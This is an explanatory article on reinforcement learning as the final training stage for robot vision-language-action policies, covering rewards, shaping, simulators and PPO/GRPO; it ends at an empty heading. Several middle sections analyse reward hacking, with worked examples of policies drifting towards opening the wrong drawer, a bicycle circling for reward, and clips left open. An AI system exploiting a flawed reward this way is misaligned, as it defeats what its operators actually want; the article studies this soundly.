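# Reinforcement learning as the last training stage for robot policies: rewards, simulators and failures

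## How robot policies are trained before reinforcement learning, and what it adds

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers used to write these functions by hand, one task at a time. Most researchers now train them from data, usually in three stages. A large neural network first trains on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, then on demonstrations of the one task it will perform. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot attempts the task repeatedly and an algorithm adjusts the policy based on the results. Researchers hope RL will make the robot succeed nearly every time and at a useful speed, which imitation alone tends not to achieve.

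Plugging in a connector is a good running example. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence had robots plug a charger into a power strip and an Ethernet cable into a recessed port. The robot has to grasp the connector, carry it over, line it up and push it in. Tasks of this kind take 30 to 120 seconds, but the hard part is the last 5 to 20. If the robot tilts the Ethernet connector slightly or hesitates as it pushes, the connector catches on the housing.

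### What the policy takes in and puts out

The policy in that work is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its core is a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. A smaller attached network, the action expert, produces motion. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a recent VLA of the same name, with about 4 billion parameters in the core and 860 million in the action expert.

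Xu and colleagues used an earlier model in the same series, π0.6. Its inputs are up to four camera images, a written instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. Its output is an action chunk, a run of 50 actions that covers one second of movement. Each action for this two-armed robot is 14 numbers, so a full chunk is 700. The robot executes only the beginning of the chunk, for instance the first 20 actions, before the policy computes another from new images. Chunks reduce the number of decisions in a task, but the robot can't react to new images while it is executing one. This matters most at the moment of contact. For the RL stage, Xu and colleagues shortened the chunk to ten actions so that the robot could react sooner.

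Most of these models produce a chunk by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. During training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk a, draws random noise ε of the same size, and blends them into τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε, with τ somewhere between 0 and 1. The network sees the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in a few small steps until a usable motion comes out. Xiaomi Robotics (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, used five steps. (A diffusion policy also starts from noise, and removes it bit by bit.)

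Flow matching starts from random noise so that the policy can learn more than one way to do a task. Some demonstrators grasp a plug from the left and others from the right, and a network that learned a single best guess would average the two and drive the gripper into the middle. With flow matching, different random starts lead to different complete grasps. However, flow matching complicates the later RL stage, because many standard RL algorithms work by raising or lowering the probability of an action, and that probability is hard to calculate for a flow-matching model.

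### Three stages of training

Pre-training teaches the network a wide range of movements and ties them to words and images. The Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, offices and factories, and then on about 10,000 hours that came mostly from robots. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026), robot manipulation makes up 74% of the training mixture, and the rest includes first-person video of human hands, navigation, simulated motions and ordinary image-and-text data. In one comparison in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, success on four tidying and packing tasks in rooms the model had never encountered rose from 26% with no pre-training on actions to 75% with 20,000 hours of it, with the later training unchanged.

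Supervised fine-tuning specializes the network for one job. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control (teleoperation), and training makes the demonstrated actions more probable in the situations where the operator took them. Xu and colleagues recorded between one and ten hours of demonstrations per task. With under ten hours per task on average, the Xiaomi model reached 75% success across four new jobs, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, compared with 40% for the older π0.5. These figures are rough because each task had only ten trials. Fine-tuning is now also a commercial service. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced an API that lets developers upload their own data and fine-tune the company's models.

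RL fine-tuning starts from the policy produced by supervised fine-tuning. The robot performs rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task, and each receives a score. Xu and colleagues ran 400 to 1,000 rollouts per task. Their method freezes the large network and trains a small one to adjust the chunks of actions that the large one proposes. Other methods retrain the whole model.

RL comes last because it can only strengthen behavior the policy already produces occasionally. If the only signal is success or failure, a robot that waves its arms at random will never seat a plug, so every rollout will score zero and the algorithm will have no way to tell which attempts were better. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations before RL to make the policy capable enough for its own attempts to be worth collecting.

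In the past, robot RL mostly started without a pre-trained generalist policy. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained robots this way in 2018 with QT-Opt, a system for grasping objects from camera images. Many later systems for physical robots did the same. Xu and colleagues note that these systems typically trained small policies from scratch on top of a standard image-recognition network and could learn a delicate task within hours, but lacked the breadth of a VLA.

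Practice does not always follow the three-stage pipeline, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also describes. The Xiaomi recipe has no RL stage, and π\*0.6 uses RL in pre-training as well. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes laboratories that still rely on imitation and human corrections, and regards getting RL to work for robots as the field's main unsolved problem. π0.7 operates an espresso machine about as well as specialist models fine-tuned with RL, with no task-specific training, but its training data included attempts by RL-trained robots. RL was still needed to produce those attempts, and π0.7 gained the benefit by imitating them.

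### What imitation leaves undone

When a policy learns by copying demonstrations, its small errors can compound. Suppose the gripper closes on the plug two millimetres off centre. No demonstrator did that, so the camera images now differ slightly from any in the demonstrations, and the policy's next action is a little less reliable. That action takes the robot further from the situations it was trained on. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), attributes to these compounding errors a familiar pattern in robotics, that getting a robot to succeed half the time is not hard but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

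A rough calculation shows how quickly mistakes can add up. A two-minute task at 50 actions per second, with 20 actions executed per chunk, takes 300 decisions. If the policy goes wrong once in a thousand decisions and recovers at once, it makes 0.3 bad decisions per attempt on average. If its first mistake instead leaves the robot in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the attempt, so that every later decision is also bad, the average is about 41. Doubling the task length raises these averages to 0.6 and about 149. Real policies fall somewhere between the two cases, since they recover from some mistakes.

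Similar arithmetic applies to jobs with several stages. If a job has ten stages that must all succeed, a robot that succeeds at each stage 95% of the time will complete the job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per stage, it will complete the job about 90% of the time. An improvement that would look minor in a test of any one stage therefore cuts the job's failure rate from about 40% to about 10%. This calculation assumes that stages fail independently and that a failed stage ends the job. A robot will do better than this if it can regrasp a dropped plug, and worse if it carries a crooked grasp into the next stage.

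Imitation learning can partly fix this problem with human corrections. A person watches the robot, takes control when it makes a mistake, and adds the correction to the training data, which then covers situations the policy actually encounters. These interventions work well for large mistakes, but they depend on the person noticing when to step in and then acting in a way worth copying. Physical Intelligence argues that they are too imprecise to improve the fine details that determine speed and consistency.

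The demonstrators' skill also limits what a policy can learn by imitation. People who teleoperate a robot are often slow and careful, and a policy that copies them well is slow and careful too. On the Ethernet task, the imitating policy would approach the port, back off, readjust and try again, sometimes several times. After RL, half of the robot's insertions were faster than any of the human demonstrations. The robot had also learned to press and wiggle the connector when it did not go in at first, which no demonstrator had done. A policy that faithfully copied the demonstrations could not have produced these results, though they come from one task in one laboratory.

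Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy to match the demonstrated actions. It penalises a two-millimetre error equally in mid-air and at the mouth of the port, although only the error at the port affects whether the plug goes in. Success depends on the whole executed attempt, and *Qwen-VLA* justifies its RL stage by arguing that no imitation objective can optimise success directly.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

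RL trains a policy with a reward, a number that scores what happened, rather than by how closely its actions resemble demonstrations. Xu and colleagues used the simplest kind, a sparse reward, which is 1 at the end of a rollout if the connector is in and 0 if not. The return is the sum of rewards over the rollout, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards, so faster success earns a higher return. With γ = 0.99 per decision, a plug that goes in after 10 decisions yields a return of 0.90, and one that takes 40 yields 0.67.

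One number at the end says little about which of the earlier actions deserved it. If the plug jams, the culprit may be the grasp, many seconds before. To spread the credit, most methods learn a value function V, an estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from the same situation, and one can estimate it as

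A = (rewards over the next few steps) + V(situation afterwards) − V(situation before).

Suppose the value is 0.8 as the gripper nears the plug and 0.5 once it has closed on the plug at a bad angle. With no reward in between, the advantage of that grasp is −0.3, so the algorithm can penalize the grasp even without seeing the plug jam. This depends on the value function, which is an estimate learned from a limited number of rollouts.

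A critic estimates the future reward for taking a given action in a given situation, so an algorithm can use it to compare two ways of pushing without trying both. If the robot chooses actions in chunks, or short sequences, training moves the critic's estimate for each chunk towards the reward collected during the chunk plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. Information about the final success therefore spreads backwards from the end of the task, one decision at a time. At 50 actions per second, a 20-second insertion takes 1,000 decisions if the robot chooses each action separately and 100 if it chooses them in chunks of ten.

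On-policy methods, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best known, learn from rollouts by the current version of the policy and need fresh ones after each update. Off-policy methods can reuse old rollouts, demonstrations and human corrections. The difference is large when every rollout occupies a real robot, and both Xu's and Amin's groups regard on-policy training as hard to carry over to hardware. Many methods of either type also penalise the policy for straying from a reference policy, often the one it started from. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which grows as the two policies' action probabilities diverge.

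Two measures recur in the results. Success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Estimating it precisely takes many trials, since 45 successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour (Xu and colleagues count per ten minutes). It combines reliability with speed, so it can favor a robot that fails more often. A robot that takes a minute per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time completes 54 insertions an hour and fails 6 times, while one that takes half a minute and succeeds 80% of the time completes 96 and fails 24 times. Which is better depends on how expensive the failures are, and one that bends a connector may be very expensive.

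### Judging the result and finding somewhere to practise

Checking automatically whether a robot has inserted a plug is harder than checking whether a computer program works, because the socket gives no signal and, on camera, a fully seated connector can look much like one that is a millimetre short. In the insertion trials of *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator judged success. A plug had to be fully seated within 190 steps. A computer memory module also had to be fully seated, but its retaining clips did not have to engage, so RL on that criterion gives a robot no reason to close them. In the work of Xu and colleagues, a person labelled every rollout and also chose when the RL policy took over from the VLA. Amin and colleagues relied on people to provide labels and corrections and to reset the scene between attempts. The alternatives are hand-written detectors for each stage of a task,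 or reward models, which learn to score video of the robot. Any error in either becomes part of what the policy learns to achieve.

The robot also needs somewhere to practise, and both real hardware and simulators have serious drawbacks. Real hardware is slow and wears out. On the Ethernet task, collecting five minutes of data on the insertion itself took about 40 minutes of experiment, and every failed push slightly wears the connector, the port and the gripper. In a simulator nothing breaks, many copies of the robot can run at once, and software can read the exact position of the plug, which automates much of the judging. But simulated friction, cable stiffness and contact forces are only approximately right, and a push that works in the simulator may jam in a real port. Varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training (domain randomisation) helps a policy tolerate these differences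 but doesn't remove them. Xu's and Amin's groups used real robots for practice, while Qwen-VLA did all its RL in a single simulator. Vedder, a co-author of π0.7, is highly confident that the winning method will be to build conventional simulations from real scenes, train the policy in them, and transfer it back to the robot.

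## Theory: what happens when the reward or the simulator is inexact

RL makes a policy better at whatever the reward measures, in the environment where it trains. Both the reward and the simulator are usually slightly wrong. Several theorems describe how such errors affect the result of training. They cover simplified problems, but some lead to simple calculations that an engineer can do before training.

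### What a KL penalty does to each outcome

Suppose the starting policy produces rollout τ with probability p₀(τ), and the rollout earns reward r(τ). With a KL penalty for moving away from that policy, training looks for new probabilities p that maximise

(average reward under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of log(p/p₀) under p, and β sets how expensive it is to move. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the same objective as the standard one for training language models on human feedback. Its solution is

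p\*(τ) = p₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(p\*/p₀) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The p₀ terms cancel and leave β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is p = p\*.

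Training therefore multiplies each rollout's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Two rollouts with the same reward keep their relative frequency, however strong the optimisation is. A rollout that the starting policy never produces stays at probability zero, which is why RL needs a policy that already succeeds occasionally. Advantage conditioning, which Amin and colleagues use for π\*0.6, relies on a related reweighting of single actions.

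When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of an outcome such as "success" is then multiplied by about 1 + (its mean reward)/β, and rescaling divides it by about 1 + (the mean reward of all rollouts)/β. So under weak optimisation an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the average over all rollouts, even if it scores lower than success.

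For example, a robot might have to open the middle one of several drawers. At the start, 20% of its rollouts succeed, 15% open a different drawer (a wrong-object failure) and 65% fail in some other way, mostly by making no progress. The reward model gives successes 0.65, wrong-object failures 0.60 and other failures 0.15, and for simplicity every rollout of one kind gets the same score. The average over all rollouts is 0.32. Wrong-object failures score nearly twice that, so they should increase. With β = 0.25, the three multipliers are 13.5, 11.0 and 1.8, and the new shares are about 49%, 30% and 21%. Successes have more than doubled, but wrong-object failures have also nearly doubled, which the success rate alone would not show.

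| β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 1 | 27% | 19% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5% | almost none |

Wrong-object failures decline only once the other failures have nearly gone and most of the remaining outcomes are wrong-object failures or successes. By then the policy is far from where it started, and the decline happens only because the reward model scores successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures. If the two scores are swapped, the success rate rises to about 45% at β = 0.15 and then falls to about 1% at β = 0.01. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports this kind of reversal across a wide range of environments, with true performance falling when an imperfect reward is optimised past a critical point. It also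 derives a rule for stopping before that point.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured scores close to those in the example on a drawer-opening policy before fine-tuning it. They treat the formula as a first approximation when RL retrains the whole policy, because training also creates new behaviour. The press-and-wiggle insertion that Xu and colleagues observed may be one such behaviour. The formula also calls for caution because a policy chooses only its actions, and physics partly determines what follows. If chance determines whether a plug catches on the housing, no policy can keep the lucky rollouts and drop the unlucky ones.

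### Progress rewards and the circling bicycle

A reward for success alone gives a robot little to go on, so engineers often add a shaped reward for progress, for instance a payment for each millimetre the plug moves towards the port. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which payments leave the best policy unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ of the situation, called a potential, such as minus the distance from plug to port. For a step from situation s to situation s′, the robot receives the extra reward

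F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

In the proof, most of the added rewards cancel when summed over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁). After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, as long as Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set Φ to zero at the end. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy can't affect it. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

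The condition on Φ at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. Suppose rollouts stop after a time limit and the designer leaves Φ at its last value. A rollout that stops a millimetre from the port then keeps the reward for its progress. If Φ is large enough, a policy that always stops just short can outscore one that sometimes inserts the plug and sometimes drops it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks this form may make an inferior policy optimal. Multiplying the original reward by a positive constant is also harmless. They traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards of the wrong form.

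In the best-known failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a program had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the paper's account as reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On a circle of radius 30 metres, with the goal far away, each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres towards the goal and 60 metres back. The program was rewarded for the first half and not penalised for the second, so it gained reward on every lap. A reward based on a potential also penalises the way back, and without discounting, the total reward for any path that returns to its starting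 point is exactly zero.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the practical benefit of shaping depends on the critic's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Adding a constant to the potential can affect training, even though it adds no preference between situations. With γ = 0.99, raising Φ by 10 everywhere lowers the extra reward at every step by 0.1, which may lead an untrained critic to rate actions the robot has tried below ones it hasn't.

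Potential-based shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If the robot is rewarded for opening the wrong drawer, adding a perfect progress term will help it learn to do so sooner.

### When a higher score can go with a worse policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable, for a given set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

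Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must always or never clean a given room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, then gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time gets a proxy reward of only 0.4 but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

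The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's return is the sum, over situations and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits, so it is linear in the visit counts. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, since those sets also contain all the small changes around some policy.

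The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It therefore doesn't cover robots with cameras and continuous joints, though a richer setting seems unlikely to make rewards easier to match. For a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a correction. An engineer choosing between ten saved versions of a policy is in this finite case, but the result does not guarantee that the reward being used is unhackable.

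Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never visit, such as pairs including a dishwashing policy that happens to solve climate change but scores badly on the dishes, so a reward that is hackable by this definition may never be hacked. But the definition also covers ordinary cases, including insertion tasks. If the reward counts a memory module as seated when its retaining clips are open, a policy that seats 95% of modules and closes half the clips outscores one that seats 90% and closes all the clips.

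Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Hacking then means that the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This suits fine-tuning, where the obvious reference is the policy before RL. But comparing the policy before and after RL can miss harmful behaviour if the policy still improves overall. In the drawer example with β = 0.25, the trained policy is better than the original unless the harm from opening the wrong drawer is nearly twice the value of a success. The trained policy may therefore count as hacking if the other drawer holds glassware, but not if it holds cutlery.

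Low prediction error on held-out data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will give low regret after optimisation either, according to Fluri and colleagues (2025), as cited by Luo and colleagues. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. This can happen because the error is an average over the test data, and training changes which rollouts are common.

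A small calculation shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's rollouts succeed and correctly score 1, 79% fail and correctly score 0, and the remaining 1% are wrong-object failures that score 1.3 by mistake. The average error is only 0.013, which looks excellent, and a test on a hundred rollouts would contain about one example of the fault. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes by about 20 (e³ ≈ 20), from 1:20 to about 1:1, so about half of all rollouts open the wrong drawer. With a correct score, almost all would succeed. Removing the penalty would make the problem worse, because the best-scoring policy would open the wrong drawer as often as it could.

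### How simulator errors add up over a task

A simulator can be wrong even when the reward is right. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the simulator and reality over one step, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any next-step event, across all states and actions. Suppose the same policy runs in both from the same starting state, with chance events matched as closely as possible. While the two runs are in the same state, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The two success rates can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is at most Tε.

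A two-minute task with 300 decisions and ε = 0.001 gives Tε = 0.3, so a 90% success rate in simulation guarantees a success rate of only 60% on the real robot. The more exact expression gives a maximum drop in success rate of 26 points instead of 30.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the corresponding bound for discounted rewards and shows that no tighter bound can be derived from ε alone. The bound in Kearns and Singh's older simulation lemma grows with the square of the time horizon, because a robot that earns reward at every step can lose more of it the longer the two runs have differed. Lobel and Parr point out that the older proof in effect lets the total error in probability exceed 100%, which makes its bound useless for long tasks.

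In a robot version of this worst case, the gripper never drops the plug in the simulator, but on the real robot it drops the plug out of reach once in a thousand decisions. The simulated success rate is 100% and the real one is 74%, although no single prediction is off by more than 0.1 percentage points. If an engineer also uses the simulator to choose the policy, the error bound doubles. The chosen policy may look up to 26 points better than it is, and the policy that is best on the real robot may look up to 26 points worse.

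But the bound is usually too pessimistic to use. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points over 300 decisions, ε would have to be below about 1 in 5,800 in every situation the robot could reach. Total variation also doesn't measure the size of an error. If a simulator always places the plug a hundredth of a millimetre from its true position, the two positions never match exactly, so ε is 1 and the bound allows a gap of 100 points, even though the error might not affect the robot's performance.

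*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma, which replaces the worst-case error with the average error on the data used to build the model, but adds a term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. This version is more realistic, but the added term grows during training because RL works by changing the policy.

An engineer may care less about the exact success rate than about whether the simulator picks the right policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts a definition from Skalse and colleagues to this question, calling a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to reality. With finitely many situations and actions, and all small changes to some policy allowed, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies score equally in the simulator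 or in reality. Unlike with rewards, limiting the choice to a finite set of policies offers no general way around this, because the return is a linear function of the reward but not of the physics.

The paper then bounds how large a wrong ranking can be. It calls a planning horizon safe if the simulator and reality can't favor opposite policies in a pair, each by more than a chosen amount. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, a per-step error of 0.001 and an effective horizon of 300 steps, a policy can earn at most 300, and the formula rules out only disagreements larger than about 69. To rule out disagreements larger than 1, the horizon has to be about 33 steps or less. That might be long enough for inserting a plug, if the robot acts in chunks, but not for the whole job.

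### Why the best simulated score is too high

Some of the gap between simulation and reality arises because training selects the policy that scores best in simulation, and it appears even if the simulator is right on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias. In domain randomisation, training looks for the policy with the highest average score across n sampled simulators, and that score overstates how well the policy will do on newly sampled ones.

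Suppose ports are either slippery or rough, with equal probability. Policy A inserts the plug 90% of the time in slippery ports and 50% in rough ones, and policy B does the reverse, so both have a true average of 70%. If training uses one randomly drawn simulator, one policy will score 90% in it, and the engineer will choose that policy and expect 90%, a bias of 20 points. With two simulators the bias averages 10 points, because half the time both draws are the same kind. With ten it averages about 5 points, and with a hundred about 1.6.

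The general proof starts from the fact that the highest score in a sample is at least as high as the score of any particular policy in that sample, including the truly best one. Averaged over many samples, the highest score is therefore at least the best policy's true score, which the chosen policy's true score can't exceed. Muratore and colleagues show that the expected bias never grows as the number of simulators increases, though it can shrink slowly. In their toy example, a catapult that may be on Mars or Venus should throw its passenger as low as possible. After 30 sampled planets, the bias was still about 0.9 metres of height.

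To decide when to stop training, they train extra policies on newly sampled simulators and measure how much better those policies perform there than the candidate policy. Training ends once an upper confidence bound on that difference is small enough. This takes a lot of computation because most of the sampled simulators are used to check the candidate, not train it.

The argument assumes that the real robot is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator models a cable as a rigid rod, a thousand of them will share the error, and the check on fresh draws won't reveal it. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) cites a hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the solutions that score best in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator reproduces poorly. For example, a policy that learned to slide a rigid cable into place would score well in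 all thousand simulators. More draws can reduce the statistical bias, but correcting the shared error requires better physics or trials on the real robot.

### What the theorems cannot say about real robots

These results don't establish how large the effects are on a physical robot. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not whether training will move from one to the other. The simulator bounds depend on ε, which nobody can measure over every contact between a plug and a port, and a robot that can regrasp a dropped plug may do far better than the bounds guarantee. The bias that Muratore and colleagues describe depends on how much policies' scores vary between simulators and whether the real robot resembles any of them.

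The reweighting formula comes closest to a usable forecast. An engineer can estimate its inputs, the frequency and mean score of each outcome, from rollouts of the starting policy, provided someone labels which failures involved the wrong object. Even then, the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the size, because the size depends on how far training moves the policy and what new behaviour appears during training.

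## Experiments in simulation: what reinforcement learning adds to an imitating policy

The reweighting formula predicts which outcomes RL will make more common, but researchers need experiments to measure by how much. Most of these experiments use simulators, where researchers can train copies of one starting policy in different ways and test them all on the same scenes, so any difference beyond chance comes from the training. The success signal is also always correct by the benchmark's definition. These conditions are good for establishing cause and effect, but they leave out the labeling errors, real contact and wear that make RL hard on a physical robot.

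### How PPO and GRPO learn from rollouts

Most of this work uses either PPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was developed to train language models to reason. Both are easiest to apply to a VLA that outputs actions as tokens. OpenVLA, an open-source model, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and assigns each bin a probability, much as a language model does with words. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of the bins chosen for its numbers.

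PPO repeats four steps:

1. The current policy performs a batch of rollouts, and the software records each action, its probability and any reward.
2. The algorithm calculates each action's advantage from the change in the value function at that decision (plus any reward), and adds the changes at later decisions, which count for less the later they come.
3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, up to a limit.
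4. Training moves the value function towards the returns that the robot actually received. The algorithm then discards the batch and starts again.

In the earlier example, the robot's bad grasp of the plug lowered the value by 0.3. Suppose the robot then adjusts its grip and raises the value by 0.1. If each later change counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the advantage of the bad grasp is −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about −0.2.

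The limit in step 3 uses the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage and "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit once it passes 12%, so a single noisy batch can't change the policy very much.

Action chunks complicate this calculation. A chunk of eight actions with seven numbers each has 56 tokens, and if each token becomes 1% more likely, the whole chunk becomes about 1.75 times as likely (1.01⁵⁶), far beyond the limit. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source training software that can calculate the probabilities per chunk, per action or per token.

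Training is slower and takes more memory if the value function needs its own large network. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead estimated value with a small network attached to OpenVLA's internal representation of the scene. Policies trained with a separate value network reached similar rewards, but training was 35% slower and used 81 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 44. With the shared design, PPO took about 42 hours on a single GPU. Zang and colleagues adopted the same design, and one of their models reached 98% success across 130 simulated tasks.

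GRPO does without a value function. The policy attempts a task several times, usually from the same starting scene, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In a group of eight rollouts with two successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every action in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training discourages a good grasp if a later push jams and the rollout fails. Such mistakes average out only over many rollouts.

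If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time produces an all-failure group about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and one that succeeds 5% of the time still does so about 66% of the time. Likewise, a policy with a 99% success rate produces an all-success group about 92% of the time. Some systems discard these uniform groups and keep sampling, but at 1% success each usable group takes about 100 rollouts.

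The evidence conflicts on whether PPO or GRPO works better. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PPO consistently beat GRPO, including a version in which all rollouts in a group began from the same state. They suspect that GRPO's estimates become unstable because each action changes the situation in which the robot takes later ones. But Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, obtained very large gains with GRPO. They discarded groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, took several steps to increase exploration and retrained the whole model. Liu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and ran each algorithm with just two random seeds, so PPO's advantage may be specific to their set-up.

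### How a flow-based policy gets a likelihood

Both algorithms need the ratio ρ, which is hard to calculate for a flow-matching policy. Such a policy draws random noise and turns it into a finished chunk through deterministic steps, so the chunk's probability depends on how likely the noise was and on how much those steps together spread out or squeeze together nearby starting points. Calculating this at every update would be very slow for a large network that outputs hundreds of numbers.

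RLinf's *πRL*, a method for fine-tuning π0 and π0.5, solves this by making the intermediate steps random. Its Flow-SDE variant adds noise at each step and adjusts the direction of movement to compensate, so that in theory the policy still produces the same range of chunks. Its Flow-Noise variant trains a small extra network to set how much noise to add. In both variants, the policy's output for a step becomes the centre of a bell curve with a known width, so a standard formula gives the probability of the point actually reached. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the path from noise to action, which PPO or GRPO can use in place of the likelihood of the action.

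Suppose, for one number in the chunk, a step lands 0.05 above the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If training then moves the centre 0.02 towards that point, the ratio for the step is exp[(0.05² − 0.03²) / (2 × 0.1²)], or about 1.08.

RLinf reports the following success rates on three simulated manipulation benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | Flow-SDE | Flow-Noise |
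|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ManiSkill3 | 38.4% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| π0, MetaWorld | 50.8% | 78.1% | 85.8% |
| π0, CALVIN | 57.5% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 40.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 43.8% | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.3% | 87.0% | 84.5% |

The two variants' results usually differ by less than 5 points. The starting model can matter much more. On CALVIN, π0 and π0.5 began within 4 points of each other, but Flow-SDE raised π0 by 4 points and π0.5 by 26. A policy's initial success rate is therefore not enough to predict how much it will gain.

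### How far RL can take a weak policy

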